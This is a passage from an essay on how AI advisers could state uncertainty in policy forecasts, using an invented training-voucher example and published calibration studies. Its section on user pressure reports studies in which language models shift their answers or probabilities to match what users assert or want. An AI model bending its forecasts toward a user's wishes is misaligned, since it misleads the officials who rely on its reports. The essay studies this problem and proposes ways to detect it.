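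One objection to bounds is that the limits are themselves judgements, since nothing in the data proves that 35 is the highest possible rate. A range without probabilities also gives an official no reason to take its middle more seriously than its ends. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, partly concede this. They now consider a sharp line between possible and impossible too rigid, and propose giving each possibility a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, including the possibility that the truth is something nobody has listed. The choice of degrees is still subjective, but they don't have to add up to 1, so an analyst who thinks of a new possibility doesn't have to lower the degrees of the others.

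An AI adviser can combine the two approaches by giving probabilities for errors it can estimate from past results and bounds for assumptions it has no data to test. The ministry in the invented training example set such bounds when it allowed for anywhere from none to half of the gain coming at other workers' expense.

### Can officials use a range?

Many economists say that officials insist on one number. Manski repeats a perhaps apocryphal story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Holtz-Eakin told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive ranges from the CBO.

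In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) also considers a better argument for single numbers: they help people with different views coordinate. Members of Congress who all accept one cost estimate can at least argue about the same bill. Manski grants that more honest estimates might not improve a divided legislature's decisions, but he sees no general reason to expect that false precision would.

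In experiments with several thousand people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and co-authors found in 2020 that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. A vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. The participants were members of the public reading estimates of facts, such as how many people were unemployed, so ministers reading AI forecasts might react differently.

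Officials can also make decisions from a range. Suppose a programme's net benefit per person is somewhere between a loss of $300 and a gain of $500, and nobody can say how likely each value is. Under the *minimax regret* rule, an official compares each option with the choice that would have been best in hindsight, and picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. If the official gives the programme to a share f of people, the worst-case shortfall per person is the larger of 300f and 500(1 − f). This is smallest, at about $188, when f is 62.5%, compared with $300 for funding everyone and $500 for funding nobody. If the official chooses the 62.5% at random, the programme also becomes a randomised trial.

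The same calculation can weight the loss and the gain by their degrees of membership. If the official gives the $300 loss a degree of 0.5 and the $500 gain a degree of 1, the loss counts half as much and the best share rises to 77%.

### How institutions state uncertainty

In 2017, the CBO estimated that a bill to repeal part of the Affordable Care Act would reduce deficits by $337 billion. It warned that people's responses were hard to predict and said it had aimed for the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes, but it did not describe the rest. Manski suggests publishing the distribution's 10th and 90th percentiles, which would make an 80% interval. A CBO analyst wrote in 2005 that an official cost estimate must by its nature be a single number, but Manski reads the law as allowing a range too. British departments already have to give upper and lower estimates of the costs and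 benefits of proposed legislation.

Since 1996, the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as *fan charts*, with shaded bands that widen further into the future. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping the charts. He thought the Bank could convey most of what they showed more directly, and he preferred alternative scenarios that show what would happen if a key assumption failed. Scenarios suit untried policies well, because a fan's width depends heavily on past forecast errors, and there may be no errors from comparable policies to use.

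Intelligence agencies and climate scientists define probability words differently. In American intelligence reports, "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it means at least 66%. An AI model has learned from both kinds of document, so it should give the number. Both groups also rate the quality of the evidence separately from the probability, and an AI adviser should do the same. A coin toss and an untried voucher program might each have a 50% chance of a good result, but a new study could change only the estimate for the voucher program.

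### Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

One of their tests resembles policy forecasting in that nobody can know the answer. The model gets a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and gives the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables supply the true chance. On average, the models gave a 34.2% chance of being within one year, but the true chance was 9.6%. Averaged over all four ranges, the five reasoning models were close to calibrated, with a confidence of 53.5% and a true chance of 54.2%. The other six models had a confidence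 of 66.5% and a true chance of 52.8%. This is encouraging for newer models, but lifespans are much better documented than the effects of vouchers.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four answers and stating 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also stress that the most accurate model, Gemini, was not the best calibrated. That is weak evidence of a difference between accuracy and calibration, because Opus's lead over Gemini disappears in rounding and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

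Models have done worse when asked to give a range for a quantity. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), the best model's 90% intervals contained 79.1% of outcomes. Vivalt's results on recent trials were much closer to the stated level.

A model whose average confidence matches its accuracy may still be no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on one narrow task, identifying the answer written by a teenager. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Some models were also consistently more confident than others, so an official who asked two of them and believed the more confident one would mostly be choosing the model that usually expresses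 more confidence.

### Pressure from the user

A model's forecast can also change because the user seems to want a different one. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that three older models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, yet gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it.

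Challenging a model's answers can also improve them, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a rule for when it does. Let c be the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when challenged, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. A challenge helps overall if the model's original accuracy is below c/(c + k). If c is 30% and k is 10%, the model's accuracy must be below 75%. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 gains 12 and loses 6, while one that starts with 90 gains 3 and loses 9. Letting the models reply at length raised c by 6 to 31 percentage points and changed k much less, so an official who challenges a forecast should let the model explain itself before it gives a new number. If the policy was never enacted, though, nobody can tell whether a changed forecast is a correction.

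In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) describe a test that does not require a known answer. They ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an unnamed third party's opinion, and then with the same opinion stated as the user's own. Suppose a model gives the training voucher a 50% chance of raising earnings, 58% after reading that somebody expects it to, and 70% after the user says "I expect it to". The first 8 points may be a reasonable response to another person's view, but the other 12 are added only because the view is the user's. Atwell and colleagues found such shifts across several models. However, some extra movement could be justified if the model knows who is asking, since a minister may know more about a bill than a stranger does.

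Officials can reduce sycophancy by asking neutral questions. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when users wrote in the first person. A model that does well when users state an opinion may still do badly when they dispute its answer, since *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found almost no relation between models' rankings in the two situations.

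Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models instructs them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user's decision, and not to flatter. An official would still need a record of a model's forecasts and their results to know whether it follows these instructions.

### The argument about Furman's staff

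In October 2026 Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, told Axios that he would choose today's AI systems over 20 staff economists if forced to pick. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that properly checked AI work is more factually reliable than any human's.

*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) reports that other veterans of economic policy objected. Jared Bernstein, who held the same post under President Biden, said the work depends on judging how people in the room are reacting and relating data to the president's agenda. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, pointed out that Furman's junior staff went on to run important institutions, which no model does. Casey Mulligan, who built AI tools at two federal offices, found that faster research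 increased the demand for economists.

Neither these objections nor Furman's claim addresses whether the confidence stated in AI forecasts is justified. Furman's claim is about factual reliability, which concerns things a fact-checker can look up. A model could summarise every voucher study correctly and still give far too narrow a range for the effect of a new voucher.

In the podcast *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), host Scott Wallsten asked how anyone will decide what to believe if every side can produce competent-looking studies overnight. That morning, Furman's system had turned a one-sentence request about Britain's minimum wage into a 90-page paper in three hours.

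The same problem existed when studies took years. In the 1990s, the research organisation RAND estimated that reducing American cocaine use by 1% would cost $783 million through drug control in producer countries but only $34 million through treatment. The Institute for Defense Analyses, using other data and assumptions, put the cost of stopping drugs near their source at a few tens of millions of dollars. Supporters of each policy cited their preferred study in Congress. A committee chaired by Manski concluded that neither study was a sound basis for policy.

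AI could make disputes over policy forecasts more common, but it also makes them easier to examine. An official can have one system apply each side's assumptions to the same data and show which assumption causes the disagreement.

### A statement for the voucher

Here is a poor answer to the question about the $1,500 training voucher:

> The voucher would raise earnings by $400 a year (80% interval: $0 to $800).

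A forecast that a training voucher would raise earnings by $400 a year could mean the average gain for all eligible adults or the gain for each person who uses the voucher. Only 18.4% of people who received a voucher in the Swiss trial used it. If Americans used vouchers at the same rate, an average gain of $400 for all eligible adults would mean about $2,200 a year for each user, which is a lot to expect from a $1,500 course. A gain of $400 for each user would raise the average by only about $74.

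The next table shows a better answer with the same central estimate. The amounts and the model's record are invented, but the precedents are real.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Effect and comparison | In the second year after receiving the voucher, people who use it would earn $400 more than the same people would have earned without it. If a fifth of eligible adults use it, average earnings among all eligible adults would rise by $80. |
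| Causal or conditional | This is an estimate of what the voucher would cause. Earnings might also be higher in a world where Congress passes it because Congress is more generous in good times, and the estimate leaves that out. |
| Baseline | Without the voucher, eligible adults would earn $60,000 on average (80% interval: $57,500 to $62,500). |
| Interval and its sources | The 80% interval for the effect on users is −$1,000 to $1,800. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between programmes and places, and the rest from bias and sampling error in the studies. Users have a 64% chance of gaining anything. |
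| Grade of evidence | Singapore has given every citizen aged 25 and over a training credit since 2016. Germany has used vouchers for unemployed people, and Switzerland has tried them on a small scale. The United States subsidises some short courses but has never offered a voucher to all adults. |
| Record | This model has forecast 12 trials of training programmes before their results came out. Its 80% intervals contained 9 of the results. None of the trials tested a national scheme. |
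| Untested assumptions | The estimate ignores higher course fees and losses to other workers. If up to half of the gain comes at other workers' expense, the central estimate for the country is between $200 and $400 per user. |
| What would change the answer | Earnings of students who use the new federal grants for short courses, or a trial that varies the share of adults with vouchers from town to town. |

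The wider interval matters for the decision. If the errors follow a bell curve, the poor statement implies a 90% chance that the voucher raises earnings, while the better one implies a 64% chance. The adviser could also give the chance that the gain reaches whatever threshold the official cares about. A gain of $300 a year would repay the $1,500 in five years if it lasted, and the better statement implies a 54% chance of a gain at least that large.

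If the adviser states the baseline separately, officials can see why they shouldn't judge the voucher by average earnings later. The baseline's interval is $5,000 wide and the voucher's expected effect on the average is $80, so officials would learn almost nothing from average earnings about whether the forecast was right.

The statement gives the number of trials because a reader who saw only the 75% coverage might take it as strong evidence of good calibration. If a model's 80% intervals contained only 60% of results in the long run, they would still contain 9 or more of 12 results about 23% of the time.

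### Ranges that are too wide or too precise

An adviser could avoid ever being wrong by giving enormous ranges. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) calls someone who disregards credible information in this way a *nihilist*, and treats this as the opposite failure to incredible certitude. Its example is a 2024 election poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. If nothing is known about the other 98.6%, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. That range is calculated correctly, but an analyst who reported only that would be ignoring what past elections revealed about how far polls tend to miss.

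A wide range can still be useful if it excludes something people believe. For example, the range from −$1,000 to $1,800 would count against a campaigner's promise that users would get an extra $5,000 a year. If a range excludes nothing relevant to the decision, the adviser should say which assumption or study would narrow it.

A language model can easily be more precise than the evidence justifies, because it can produce a probability for anything. For example, a voucher that pays every adult's wages for a year of retraining has no close precedent, so no model has a track record on policies like it. Yet a 63% chance that the voucher would raise earnings would look just like a forecast backed by hundreds of results. An AI adviser could instead give probabilities only for the parts with good evidence, such as how much a year of schooling adds to pay. For the rest, such as how employers would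 cope with workers' absences, it could show the result under several stated assumptions. If an official still wants one number, the adviser can offer a best guess and say that no track record supports it.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI systems will deal with unobserved outcomes better than people do. They point out that machine-learning researchers usually fill gaps in data by assuming that the missing values resemble the observed ones, and they found no use of weaker assumptions that yield a range. This is a fair criticism of those methods. But an official can ask a language model to report bounds, and Dominitz and Manski didn't test whether it can do so.

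### Keeping the adviser answerable

A government can build the missing record by saving forecasts in a register before it makes each decision. Each entry would contain the full statement for every option the government is considering, along with the model's version, the prompt, the documents supplied to the model and the method for scoring the forecast later. Including every option prevents officials from registering only the forecasts for policies they expect to adopt. They should also save every run, because an office could otherwise run the model ten times and register only the most convenient forecast.

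The model should make its forecast before it learns what the minister wants. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) has an AI agent do something similar within a single conversation. The agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message, so that it can compare any later revision with what it originally had reason to believe. If forecasts and their revisions were recorded this way in a register, officials could see whether a forecast changed because of a new study or only because somebody complained.

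Evaluators would then score the forecasts for any policies that governments later enact or try, including pilots, partial versions and adoptions elsewhere. Distinguishing 80% coverage from 70% takes roughly 140 cases. If a ministry registers 60 options a year and a tenth of them eventually get a credible evaluation, it would need more than 23 years of proposals to supply that many. Twenty governments with a shared register would collect enough proposals in 14 months, though they would still have to wait for the evaluations. The policies that get evaluated will also differ from those that don't, so evaluators should report results separately for each grade of evidence.

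A register also allows a test that needs no outcomes at all. A forecaster who learns more about a policy should revise the forecast, but if the stated uncertainty is right, the typical size of the revisions is predictable:

variance of revisions = variance of the first forecast − variance of the later forecast

Suppose a model forecasts the effects of various programmes and gives each forecast a standard deviation of $312, as in the poor statement about the voucher. A year later, it updates the forecasts and gives each a standard deviation of $250. The revisions should have a standard deviation of √(312² − 250²), or about $187. If the forecasts typically move by $500, the first intervals were too narrow, even if no government adopts any of the programmes. The CBO's estimate of how many people would lose coverage without the insurance requirement fell by almost half before the requirement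 ended, so intervals around such estimates could have failed this test before any outcome was observed. The test would miss a model that never revises its forecasts, or one whose errors no later study corrects.
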